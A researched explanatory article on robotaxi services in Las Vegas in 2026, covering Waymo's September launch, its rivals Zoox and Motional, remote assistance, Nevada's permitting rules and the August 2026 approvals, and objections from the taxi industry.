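# Robotaxis in Las Vegas: Waymo's 2026 launch and its competition with Zoox and Motional

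## What is a robotaxi service, and why do companies want to run one in Las Vegas?

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire while software does the driving. As of early December 2026, three companies operate robotaxis in Las Vegas, competing for much the same riders in a small, busy district around the Strip, the resort stretch of Las Vegas Boulevard. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox has carried members of the public there since September 2025, at first for free, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Motional, which the carmaker Hyundai controls, offers its cars through the ride-hailing company Uber. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was the last to open to the public, on 14 September 2026, as Chen reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (2026). This was its first service in Nevada, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las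 Vegas*. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) nonetheless calls Waymo the clear leader, with service in 15 US cities.

### From request to dropoff

Booking a robotaxi works much like booking an ordinary ride-hailing trip. To get from a Strip resort to the Las Vegas Convention Center, for example, a visitor opens an app and enters a destination, and the operator's computers assign a nearby car. Waymo and Zoox take bookings through their own apps. Motional has no app for riders, but people who order an Uber may be matched with one of its cars.

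Before its self-driving system, the Waymo Driver, operates in a new area, Waymo maps the area in detail, down to the lane markers, stop signs, curbs and crosswalks (Waymo, 2020). The car compares what its sensors detect with this map to work out exactly where it is. It doesn't rely on satellite positioning alone, because the signal can weaken. Waymo gives the example of shops with dips in the curb that look like driveways but aren't. The map records the difference because another car could pull out of a real driveway. Zoox and Motional have their own hardware and software, but their cars face the same basic tasks.

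A Waymo car senses the street around it with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Cameras pick up things that depend on color and markings, such as traffic lights. Radar measures an object's distance and speed, and it works in rain and fog. Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar in its sixth-generation hardware fill in when something limits a camera's view.

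Software then sorts the objects into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and so on, and predicts what each might do next. It has to consider several paths for each, because a person at the curb may stay there, step off or turn around. The system uses the map, the objects and the predictions to plan a path for the car and set its speed, lane and steering, and it keeps revising the plan as the scene changes. If the main computer fails, a second one should bring the car to a safe stop, and the brakes and steering have backups too.

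When the software can't decide how to proceed, the car sends a question to staff elsewhere, an arrangement called remote assistance. Waymo (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. The person supplies context while the software stays in control and keeps using its own sensors, so the problem may clear up before the answer arrives. Waymo adds in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these staff don't watch cars continuously and that the software can reject their suggestions. Remote assistance differs from remote driving, which Tesla allows its staff to do at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla lists Las Vegas among its next cities.

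In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including all three in Las Vegas, how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo has, however, published figures that limit how much help its staff could be giving. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides and covered more than four million miles a week. Seventy people around the clock provide 11,760 hours of staff time a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, or under 11 seconds per mile, even if they are never idle. Remote staff therefore can't be doing much of the driving, though they could still be answering a short question on most rides.

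The companies also assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. This case shows that the assurance doesn't hold without exception, but not how common such errors are.

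Motional reported that information takes an average of 300 milliseconds to travel from car to staff, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 feet in that time. The delay would matter a great deal if staff were steering the car remotely, but it matters less when they are answering a question. Several companies also told Markey's office that their cars often pull over when the connection is lost or slow.

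### Where the cars can go, and who is aboard

A robotaxi company picks up and drops off riders only within a mapped zone called its service area, which riders can usually see in the app. Waymo's first service area in Las Vegas ran from Sahara Avenue south to Boulder Junction, and from Winchester west to the eastern side of Spring Valley, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

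Riders can't easily see a service's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a self-driving system is meant and permitted to work. A freeway can run through a service area and still lie outside the domain. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, so trips across town had to use ordinary streets. Bad weather can also put a whole city outside the domain for a day. TechSpot reports Waymo's warning that severe conditions could force it to suspend operations in places with harsher winters, such as Denver. Charging fares requires separate permission, which in Nevada comes from a state regulator, the Nevada Transportation Authority.

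Robotaxi rides also differ in whether a company employee is in the car. On a supervised ride, an employee called a safety driver watches the software and can take over. A driverless ride has no employee in the vehicle. The word "autonomous" can describe either kind. In July 2026, for example, Waymo wrote that it was autonomously driving its new Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars "with an autonomous specialist present", which means with a safety driver. Waymo wrote in the same post that driverless trips in a new city usually open to employees first, then to the public.

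Motional's 2026 service in Las Vegas shows why the distinction between supervised and driverless robotaxis matters. Its cars became available on Uber there on 13 March, in what Major, in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), called a "supervised service phase". The driverless service began on 2 December, as Broderick reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). A passenger could have used the same app and ridden in the same model of car in November and December, but only the December ride could have been driverless. For the company, the change is mostly about money. A supervised robotaxi needs a paid person in the front as well as costly equipment, so it is hard to see how it could charge less than an ordinary taxi.

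### Why Las Vegas

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, told reporters that self-driving cars were on course to become more profitable for Uber than rides with human drivers. Whether they do depends heavily on how many hours a day each car earns money. TechSpot's main practical argument for Las Vegas is that cars can work nearly around the clock there, which pays off the high upfront cost of sensors, computers and maps sooner.

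Official figures support the argument, at least for volume. The Las Vegas Convention and Visitors Authority (LVCVA), the local tourism agency, counted 38,545,700 visitors in 2025, or more than 100,000 arrivals a day. Its *Summary of Monthly Tourism Indicators for Las Vegas, NV* (2026) also lists 5,988,200 convention attendees, about 150,300 hotel rooms and 54,988,547 airport passengers. The airport figure overstates the number of possible customers because it includes residents and people passing through, and counts both arrivals and departures.

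Visitor numbers vary little from month to month. In 2025, the busiest month (April) had only about 12% more visitors per day than the quietest (July). Hotels were 88.8% full on weekends and still 76.6% full midweek. A fleet sized for a good week would not sit idle for a whole season, as it might in a ski town. These figures don't show demand by hour, so the case for night-time business rests on the common knowledge that the city's casinos stay open all night.

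Geography also helps, because the big destinations are close together. Most of the Strip lies in unincorporated Clark County, outside the city of Las Vegas, and Harry Reid International Airport, which the Clark County Department of Aviation's *Statistics* page lists as county property, is right beside the resorts. Zoox began serving the airport on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first airport, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026), and KTNV listed the destinations as several Strip resorts, the Convention Center and the Sphere, a large concert venue. Those few places cover a good part of what a visitor might want, so a company can offer a usable service after mapping a few square miles, which would be much harder in a sprawling commuter city.

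Las Vegas also gets very little snow. That used to be close to a requirement for a robotaxi service, and most commercial services are still in warm cities, but Waymo now carries the public in Denver too. Good weather still helps because it keeps cars on the road for more days of the year.

The market is not growing, however. When Waymo announced its plans for the city, Future Transport-News described its market as residents and more than 40 million visitors a year. The 2025 visitor total was below 40 million and 7.5% lower than in 2024. From January to October 2026, visitor numbers were almost flat at 32.3 million, while convention attendance rose 9.9%, according to Focal News' *Las Vegas October Visitation Rises 1.3% as Convention Attendance Jumps 11.5%* (2026). Passenger traffic at Harry Reid International Airport has done worse. August 2026 was its 19th month of decline in a row, as Stutz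 reported in *Saved by the high rollers* (2026), and Focal News' *Harry Reid Airport Passenger Traffic Slips 5% in October, Extending 2026 Decline* (2026) gives 43,076,215 passengers for the first ten months, down 7.05%. Traffic is falling from a high level, since the airport ranks 2025 as its third-busiest year ever. Still, the three robotaxi companies can't count on more tourists, so they will have to win most of their rides from taxis, from human Uber and Lyft drivers, and from each other.

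### What makes it hard

The crowds that supply customers also make driving harder. A car turning into a resort has to cross a sidewalk that may be full of people at midnight, some of them drunk and many looking at the lights. A robotaxi's predictions are least reliable for people who stop or change direction without warning. It is safest to wait for a clear gap, but on a Saturday night that may take a long time and hold up a line of traffic.

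The resort owns its driveway, and a state permit doesn't entitle a robotaxi company to stop there. The company needs the owner's agreement and a workable spot among the taxis, valets and tour buses, so a robotaxi may be unable to stop at a hotel's front door even when the hotel is well inside the service area.

Events concentrate demand in an hour or two. On 13 August 2026, Waymo announced a dedicated pickup and dropoff area, with its own signs, at Allegiant Stadium, where the Las Vegas Raiders football team plays. Presumably Waymo and the stadium wanted to avoid having driverless cars try to locate individual riders while the whole crowd left at once. Conventions cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Fabtech, a trade show in October 2026, was expected to draw about 40,000 people.

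When a construction crew moves the cones, the lanes in a robotaxi's stored map are wrong, and the car has to rely on its sensors instead. Waymo says its system recognizes construction and responds to temporary stop signs, but finding the right way around a closure is harder than detecting it, and the car may need remote assistance.

Heat probably deserves more attention than it gets. Summer afternoons in Las Vegas regularly pass 104°F (40°C). Waymo says it designs its cameras for thermal stability, so the main problem may be battery drain rather than sensor failure. All three companies use electric vehicles, and air conditioning and computer cooling draw on the same battery as the motor. In July, the cars should therefore spend more time charging and less time earning fares, which makes it harder to work the long days that are supposed to pay for them.

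### Main dates

- 2022: Motional and Uber begin testing in Las Vegas, with safety drivers.
- 10 September 2025: Zoox announces free public rides on and near the Strip.
- 13 March 2026: Motional's supervised rides open to Uber customers.
- August 2026: Zoox starts charging.
- 3 September 2026: Zoox begins serving the airport.
- 14 September 2026: Waymo opens to the public.
- 2 December 2026: Motional's driverless rides begin on Uber.

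## Who decides which robotaxis may charge passengers in Las Vegas?

The Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA), a state agency, decides which companies may sell robotaxi rides in Las Vegas. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the testing and operation of self-driving cars on public roads, and the Clark County Department of Aviation controls access to the airport. The county government and the city of Las Vegas have very little power over robotaxis on their streets because state law prevents local governments from writing special rules for them.

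### The Department of Motor Vehicles

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) divided the work between the two state agencies. The DMV already had to regulate self-driving cars on the road. The bill revised the requirements for testing and operating them and created a separate permit system for companies that sell rides.

A company that tests on public roads must prove that it carries $5 million of insurance and report any traffic incident to the DMV within 10 days, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi plans for Nevada move forward with testing permit*, a news article from September 2025. Tesla got its testing permit around that time, about ten months before it received any permit from the NTA.

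A company that operates driverless cars can't necessarily charge for rides. Waymo went driverless in Las Vegas in early July 2026, according to Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10*. It could charge passengers only after the NTA approved it in August, according to Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*.

How the agencies divide authority matters most when something goes wrong. The law on paid rides, chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (Nevada Legislature, 2026), bars the NTA from regulating anything that falls under the DMV's own chapter, 482A. The NTA can revoke a company's permit or fine it up to $100,000 per violation, but only for a willful violation that endangers the public in a way unrelated to chapter 482A. If a software fault made robotaxis run stop signs, the DMV would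 be mainly responsible for dealing with it.

The NTA's regulations are in the Nevada Administrative Code, under the same title as the statute, the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026). They let NTA staff check the markings and decal on a working robotaxi, but not whether it meets the DMV's requirements. They also let the NTA suspend a permit for up to 60 days over anything that may endanger public safety. This power sounds broader than the statute, and a company could argue that it doesn't cover how its cars drive.

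### The NTA permit

Under Chapter 706B, any company that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles for compensation needs an Autonomous Vehicle Network Company permit (network company permit). This applies even if another company built the vehicles. That is probably why an Uber subsidiary applied for a permit in 2026 even though Uber's partners supply the cars.

The NTA has limited discretion to refuse a permit. It must issue one within 30 days of finding that an applicant meets the requirements, and chapter 706B does not make approval depend on whether the city needs more cars.

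The number of robotaxis a company may run depends largely on the application fee it pays. The fee is $6,000 for up to 100 cars in the first 12 months, $30,000 for up to 500, $60,000 for up to 1,000, $150,000 for up to 2,500 and $300,000 for up to 5,000, or $60 per car at the top of each bracket. The permit's vehicle limit matches the fee, so a limit of 1,000 or 5,000 reflects the bracket the company chose and isn't necessarily an estimate of how many robotaxis Las Vegas can absorb.

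Permit holders must follow some rules that protect riders. A company must publish its rates and how it calculates fares, and offer an estimate before the rider gets in. It can take only electronic payment. It can't charge extra because a passenger has a disability, and if it has no wheelchair-accessible car available, it must direct the passenger to a provider that has one, if one exists. The NTA doesn't set fares, but a company must file any new base rate before using it. During a declared emergency, the company can't charge more than the base rate on file.

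Other rules protect the taxi trade at the curb. A robotaxi waiting for a booking can't park within 50 feet of a taxi stand without special permission, though it may stop there for a passenger who has booked it. It also can't wait for a booking in a passenger loading zone.

### What the county and the city control

Under chapter 706B, a local government can't tax a permitted robotaxi company, charge it a special fee or require it to get a local operating permit. It also can't impose any other requirement that doesn't apply to everyone who drives in its area. It can still enforce ordinary traffic law and require the same business license that other companies need. These limits affect Clark County more than the city of Las Vegas, because most of the Strip is outside the city.

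Airports are the big exception, because they can require their own permit, charge a fee and set further conditions. The county can therefore keep a permitted robotaxi away from the terminals at Harry Reid International Airport, though not off the Strip. The NTA's August approvals include the airport in the permitted area, but a company also needs authorization from the county's aviation department to serve it.

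Local governments also decide where companies can build depots. On 2 December 2026, the Las Vegas City Council unanimously approved a yard for cleaning, charging and repairing driverless cars in the city's Arts District (Focal News, *Las Vegas Council Greenlights Robotaxi Yard in Arts District*, 2026). Dozens of business owners, landlords and others had urged the council to reject it. Many objected to the site rather than the technology. "It is a great idea; it is the wrong location," said Becky Miller, a local landlord. The council attached conditions, including money for public art and a pedestrian walkway. A city can negotiate such terms over a robotaxi company's use of land even though it can't bargain over the cars.

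### The August 2026 approvals

On 20 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners voted unanimously to approve three applications for Clark County. Tesla may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the first 12 months after it receives its permit (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). Waymo and Aviari Services may each run up to 1,000.

Aviari is "a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber Technologies", according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Engadget reported that Uber plans to use its allowance with Zoox and Motional. The three applications moved quickly. The authority's *2026 Public Notices* (2026) dates Aviari's notice to 13 July, 38 days before the vote.

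The vote alone didn't let any of the companies start charging. NTA staff first had to verify that each one met the conditions, which draw on the statute and regulations:

- The company must inspect every car before its first paid trip and at least once a year after that, and give the NTA the inspection documents.
- It must carry at least $1.5 million of insurance per crash, less than a third of what a testing company needs.
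- It must submit its rates before offering rides to the public, and let the NTA review information about its app.
- It must report crashes to the NTA.
- It must give first responders an emergency contact who is available 24 hours a day.
- It must start service within 120 days of receiving the permit, or it forfeits its rights unless the NTA allows otherwise.
- It must get the NTA's approval before changing its service area, its operational design domain or other operating limits.

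Engadget relayed a report that Tesla could expand statewide just by notifying the NTA. That conflicts with the agency's own statement, which limits the approvals to Clark County and requires prior approval for a change of area.

The crash-reporting rule will give the public only limited information. Under chapter 706B, a company files one report covering its first six months and another covering its first twelve. Each lists the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average payouts for injuries and property damage. These reports are confidential, and the NTA publishes only combined figures. The reports cover only the time from when the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger gets out, so they omit crashes that happen while a car is empty and waiting for a request. Waymo's first report isn't due until spring 2027.

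Zoox holds the first permit that Nevada issued, numbered 001, according to Electrek. In 2025, the permit allowed 65 vehicles and only free rides, according to Gioino's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (2026). The NTA amended it on 16 July 2026 to allow 100 vehicles and paid fares. Zoox began charging on 10 August, after it obtained a federal exemption for its car, which has no steering wheel.

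| Permit holder | Most vehicles allowed | NTA decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Zoox | 100 | 16 July 2026 (amendment) |
| Tesla Robotaxi | 5,000 | 20 August 2026 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 20 August 2026 |
| Aviari Services (Uber) | 1,000 | 20 August 2026 |
| Total | 7,100 | |

The three August approvals cover 7,000 vehicles, and Zoox's 100 bring the total to 7,100, but press reports often gave higher figures. Ranked News' *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch story, put the August approvals at 8,000, although its own breakdown adds up to 7,000. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Nevada Approves Large-Scale Robotaxi Deployment by Tesla, Uber, and Waymo* (2026) repeated the 8,000, and Nakamura (2026) compared it with the size of the taxi fleet. Perhaps someone counted Uber's 1,000 twice, once for each of its partners. A total of 8,100 also circulated, which is the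 mistaken 8,000 plus Zoox's 100.

These numbers are upper limits that the companies don't have to reach. In August, Zoox was running roughly 50 vehicles in Las Vegas, half of what its permit allowed. A June recall of nearly all of Waymo's US fleet covered just under 3,900 cars, so Waymo would have had to send about a quarter of them to Las Vegas to reach 1,000.

### Tesla: from 10 cars to 5,000

Tesla has the widest gap between the number of vehicles it requested and the number it was permitted. It applied for 5,000 vehicles across Clark County, with service to Harry Reid International and Henderson Executive airports, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) of 5 June. On 27 July, the authority gave it a permit for 10.

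That first permit limited Tesla to an approved corridor along the Strip and a top speed of 45 miles per hour. The cars couldn't pick up passengers within a quarter mile of the airport unless the airport and other authorities agreed. Each car had to carry the label "Robotaxi", and Tesla had to tell riders before each trip that the vehicle was driverless. The permit also required "appropriate human supervision". Gioino read this as a step back from Austin, where Tesla had offered some rides without a safety monitor in the car since January. But the phrase may not have meant a safety driver, since remote supervision would fit better with telling riders that the car was driverless.

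An NTA spokesperson told Gioino that the permit for 10 vehicles was an interim one and that a hearing would decide on Tesla's full request for 5,000. The commissioners approved all 5,000 only 24 days later, which supports the spokesperson's account, because the approval would be hard to explain if they had concluded in July that Tesla couldn't handle more than 10. Before the approval, the permit had looked like a rebuff. Gioino suggested that the NTA was treating Zoox's gradual expansion as a template, and Electrek noted that regulators hadn't publicly explained the cut.

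At the August hearing, Eric Early, the chief engineer of Tesla's Cybercab, said that 5,000 vehicles had always been a ceiling and that the company would be "extremely happy and satisfied" with up to 2,500 within a year, Dnistran reports in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis*. A permit for 2,500 would have cost half as much, but the extra $150,000 is a small amount for Tesla, and the higher bracket lets it go beyond 2,500 vehicles without making another request.

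Early also said that technology wasn't the reason Tesla would fall short of 5,000. Electrek disagreed, calling the software the bottleneck. It estimated that in mid-August Tesla had only about 20 driverless robotaxis operating at once nationwide, so even 10 more in Las Vegas would have increased that fleet by half. On that evidence, 2,500 in one county within a year was a very ambitious target. Tesla did expand soon afterwards, though not on that scale. Condon reports in *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* that on 3 September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, onto the streets of Austin.

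It is unclear whether Tesla was carrying any passengers in Las Vegas by early December 2026. In August, it was hiring there and spending $3.1 million on converting a 37,000-square-foot building, but it hadn't said when rides would start. When Waymo opened on 14 September, Zoltek (2026), in *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*, described it as joining Zoox. That suggests Tesla had no prominent service at the time, though it isn't proof, since the description also omitted Motional's supervised cars, which were already on Uber. The 120-day rule doesn't settle the matter either, because even if Tesla received its full permit on the day of the vote, its deadline would not come until 18 December.

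### Objections from the county and the taxi trade

Clark County complained that it has to deal with robotaxis but has no part in approving them. "We are directly impacted by the operations of the robotaxis," a county spokesperson told Gioino, naming the fire department, business licensing and the airport among those affected. The county was still working out how best to handle the robotaxis.

The August conditions address a small part of this. Firefighters will at least have someone to call at any hour about a car blocking their way. Tesla also told the hearing that it was working with law enforcement on a five-minute video to guide first responders through emergencies involving its cars. Neither measure gives the county a say in how many robotaxis arrive or where they go.

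Opposition from taxi companies was more organized. On 13 August, a week before the vote, eight companies filed a protest against Aviari's application and a petition to take part in the proceedings. The group, which includes Nevada Yellow Cab and Nevada Checker Cab, operates more than 1,000 taxis.

The companies mainly objected to the number of robotaxis. The NTA was about to allow roughly twice as many as the 3,530 or so taxis authorized in Clark County, where a separate state agency, the Taxicab Authority, has limited the number of taxis for decades. The companies argued that too many vehicles for hire can worsen congestion and service, and put operators under financial pressure to cut corners on safety. They asked why the state should let robotaxi companies avoid the limit if it believes this about taxis. They also pointed out that regulation fixes their fares, while they could not know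 how Aviari would set its own.

Ride-hailing had already weakened the case for the limit. Tamer Cetin, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley who has studied taxi markets, told The Nevada Independent that many taxi rules were outdated by the time ride-hailing reached Las Vegas in the mid-2010s. He thinks strict regulation made sense when taxis had no competitors.

The law doesn't help the taxi companies much either. They cited chapter 706, which governs traditional carriers and includes a policy of discouraging competition that may harm the public or the industry. But chapter 706B forbids the NTA to apply chapter 706 to robotaxi companies that operate within the robotaxi law. The taxi companies are therefore objecting to the legislature's decision to regulate the same trip under two different systems.

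They also raised safety concerns, citing the June recall, which followed Waymo cars driving into closed highway work zones, and a federal investigation into whether Tesla's system detects when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras. They described Waymo cars that got stuck in July 4 crowds in San Francisco and had to be towed. These concerns are reasonable, since Las Vegas has plenty of roadworks, glare and crowds. However, none of the incidents involved Aviari, and the law leaves most questions about how the cars drive to the DMV.

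The companies' best complaint was about procedure. They had requested Aviari's application through the NTA's public records process but said they had not received even a redacted copy, which would make it hard to object properly. The NTA's regulations generally make filed documents public, and the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Waymo offered a redacted version for viewing at the agency's office.

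The NTA's presiding officer denied both the protest and the petition before the meeting, reasoning that the two filings made essentially the same arguments, which had already failed.

Taxi owners can also enter the business. Under a provision reproduced in Public.Law's *NRS 706.88398*, the Taxicab Authority must let a licensed taxi company use driverless cars if the company holds the necessary NTA permits and the cars meet the DMV's and the Taxicab Authority's rules. The company would still need to get the technology, perhaps by working with a robotaxi developer. The protest warned that Aviari's approval could put thousands of employees out of work, but they could lose their jobs just as easily if their own companies switched to driverless cars.

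Any larger change is up to the legislature, whose next regular session begins in February 2027. A state spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that people who want different rules for paid transportation should pursue them there. Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the state department that includes the NTA, said he supported the agency's commitment to evaluate the robotaxi rules and adjust them when appropriate as the companies grow.

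## What did Waymo open in September 2026, and who can ride?

On 14 September 2026, Waymo began carrying members of the public in driverless cars in a zone of about 24 square miles around the Strip. It admitted riders gradually, so people had to download Waymo's app and wait their turn, and they still had to on 24 November. Waymo started with a few dozen cars, most of them Ojais, the four-passenger electric vans that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for it.

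### From announcement to public rides

Waymo announced the service on 3 November 2025, promising rides "beginning next summer", and its cars started work the same day. Waymo (2025) called this a return to Las Vegas, where it had taken its cars on and off for years, and described the driving as similar to that in cities it already served. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, reports a mixed fleet of Jaguar I-Paces and Zeekr RT vans, which Waymo later renamed Ojai.

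Waymo starts in each new city by mapping it. In Las Vegas, safety drivers rode in the cars during this stage, and people might have spotted them in places including the Strip, Interstate 15 and Paradise Road, according to Secret Las Vegas, a local news and events site. The trips also gave Waymo practice with the city's crowds of pedestrians and its wide, complicated intersections.

Waymo's next step was to remove the safety drivers. On 8 July 2026, it wrote that it would "soon begin" driverless trips in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, with its own employees as the first passengers. Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo gave no date for public rides. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that driverless rides in Las Vegas had started that day and that the other three cities would follow within weeks. Both accounts could be right, because Waymo's post covered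 four cities and Las Vegas may have gone first. Electrek also dated the change to early July. Employees were therefore probably the only passengers in the driverless cars for nearly ten weeks, after about eight months of supervised driving.

The Nevada Transportation Authority then approved paid rides on 20 August. A week before the vote, Waymo had announced its partnership with the Raiders and Allegiant Stadium and encouraged fans to sign up in the app.

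Waymo carried its first public riders in Las Vegas 25 days after the vote and about a week before the end of summer, keeping the promise it made in 2025.

### The service area

Waymo's zone runs from Sahara Avenue in the north to Boulder Junction in the south, with the Strip in between, and from Winchester in the east to the edge of Spring Valley in the west. Popa gives these boundaries, as does Herger (2026) in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*.

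On 21 October, Waymo referred to its "current 24 square mile service area". Some coverage got the size wrong. Popa, for example, wrote "nearly 24 miles", which sounds like a length of road; the Strip is only about four miles long. A rectangle of six miles by four has the same area as the zone and measures about seven miles from corner to corner, so most trips should be short.

The published boundaries exclude downtown Las Vegas, including the casinos around Fremont Street, because it is north of Sahara Avenue. At least one travel outlet wrongly included it. Unless the zone grows, visitors can't take a Waymo all the way from a Strip resort to Fremont Street.

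Las Vegas mayor Shelley Berkley welcomed the service in Waymo's 2025 announcement and talked about getting people around "from the Strip and beyond". But the zone Waymo opened stops at Sahara Avenue, where the Strip meets the city limits.

The zone is small by Waymo's standards. Waymo's *Where you can go* page lists 315 square miles for the Phoenix area and more than 120 for Los Angeles, and even in Austin, riders started with 37. Size matters less to visitors, because the resort district is compact and the zone covers most of the Strip. But it leaves out most of the suburbs where residents live.

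The zone does not appear to have grown since the launch. The size Waymo gave on 21 October, when it began serving Harry Reid International Airport, matches the September figure. On 27 October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory, all in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its list of announcements showed no Las Vegas expansion by 24 November. Waymo says it plans to serve more of the region over time, which would need the Nevada Transportation Authority's approval. The map in Waymo's app is more reliable than those in news articles because Waymo can update it sooner.

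Waymo's rides in Las Vegas will probably stay on ordinary streets. Its cars drove on Interstate 15 during supervised testing, but Waymo's *Announcements* page mentions freeway trips for riders only in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Miami. Avoiding the freeway adds few miles in such a compact zone, but it may make trips slower, because Interstate 15 runs beside the Strip and local drivers use it to get around the traffic there.

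### Who can ride

Waymo said it was "gradually adding riders in Las Vegas" and would tell anyone who downloaded the app when their turn came. The launch headlines made the service sound more open than that. Herger wrote that the cars were available to the general public "as of today". Reuters, in a story that KSL carried, also began with rides for the general public, but explained further down that Waymo would invite riders.

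More than 100,000 people had registered interest by the launch, according to Popa. Waymo hasn't published how many of them it has admitted.

As of 24 November, Waymo's announcements page had no notice that Las Vegas was open to everyone. When Waymo fully opens a city, it announces that anyone can download the app and ride, often adding that no invite code is required. It had posted these notices for Nashville, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, among others. On 11 November, Waymo's service area page still listed Las Vegas as admitting riders gradually, but this is weaker evidence because the page listed Houston the same way almost three months after Houston had opened to everyone.

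No report of a full opening had appeared by early December. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because Waymo tends to announce these openings on the day they happen.

The wait in Las Vegas isn't unusual so far. Waymo's posts, including Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), give these dates for other cities that it opened in 2026:

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone |
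|---|---|---|
| Dallas | February | 4 August |
| Houston | February | 20 August |
| Nashville | April | 25 June |
| San Diego and Tampa | 1 September | 14 October |
| Denver | 1 September | Not by 24 November |
| Las Vegas | 14 September | Not by 24 November |

Waymo hasn't said when it will open to everyone in Las Vegas. That step took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa and around six months in Dallas and Houston. If Las Vegas falls in that range, it could open to everyone at any time between now and the spring.

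Admitting riders gradually suits Las Vegas worse than most cities because so many potential customers stay for only a few days. A resident can wait a month for an invitation, but a visitor who downloads the app at the hotel may go home before one arrives. Waymo seems well aware of this, since it described opening Dallas to everyone as a new way for "tourists and other visitors" to get around. Until it opens Las Vegas to everyone too, Waymo is competing for only part of the tourist trade, whatever the size of its fleet.

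It is less clear whether visitors who already use Waymo at home, in Los Angeles or Phoenix for example, can ride in Las Vegas right away. Waymo doesn't promise them immediate access in its notices, so they may want to check the app before counting on a ride.

### Booking through the app

Waymo takes its own bookings in Las Vegas, where it competes with Uber. In Atlanta and Austin, the two companies are partners, and Waymo's cars are available only through Uber.

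Several of Waymo's general rules matter more in Las Vegas than in a commuter city. The account holder must unlock the car in person and stay with any guests for the whole trip, so a rider can't order a car to take a drunk friend home alone. An Ojai carries four passengers, so a party of six needs two cars, and each car needs someone who has been admitted to the service.

The car waits at the pickup point for up to five minutes, and the app counts down the time. On a busy road it may have to leave sooner to avoid blocking traffic. If the dropoff spot is poor, the rider can tap a button in the app or on the car's screen to make the car pull ahead and look for another spot nearby. Riders can add up to four stops to a trip, but they have to take their belongings at each one because a different car will come for the next leg.

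Waymo has announced accounts for teenagers in Phoenix and Nashville, which require permission from a parent or guardian. It has announced nothing similar for Las Vegas, so a 16-year-old may not be able to ride alone there.

### How many cars

Reuters reported that Waymo was starting with "a few dozen vehicles" and planned to add more over time. That remains the only count for Las Vegas, and it may be well out of date. Waymo's permit allows 1,000 cars, so a fleet of 50 would have been 5% of the limit.

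The small fleet is probably a major reason Waymo is admitting riders slowly. Waymo's national figures for February 2026 imply about 19 rides per car per day. At that rate, 50 cars in Las Vegas would give about 950 rides a day and need more than three months to give each of the 100,000 people who had signed up a single ride. Las Vegas trips may be shorter than average, so each car could make more of them, but not enough to clear that backlog quickly. Fifty cars is also only about two per square mile, and some will be charging at any given time. If Waymo had opened to everyone on the first day, most people would have faced a long wait or found no car at all.

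Waymo didn't have many Ojais to send, either. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* put the commercial fleet at about 300 when the van was serving Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, before the launches in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. Popa names those three as the first cities where Ojais make up most of the fleet. (Herger names only Las Vegas, overlooking the two that opened on 1 September.) Three new fleets within two weeks must have strained the supply. But a shortage of vans can't fully explain the wait in Las Vegas, because San Diego needed them too and opened to everyone in six weeks.

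Las Vegas was Waymo's fifteenth US city, according to *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (Loupia, 2026) and Waymo's own list of service areas. Herger, however, counted 16 metropolitan areas. Waymo had about 4,000 cars nationwide as of May 2026, according to Alvarez.

### The Ojai and its sensors

The Ojai (pronounced "Oh, hi") is Waymo's newest vehicle in public service. Waymo installs the van's self-driving equipment at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. The Ojai first carried public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco in May 2026, about four months before the Las Vegas service opened.

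It was also the first vehicle to carry the public with the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and outside microphones that help the car detect sirens. The sensors have overlapping views and cover the whole area around the vehicle, up to 500 meters (nearly a third of a mile) away.

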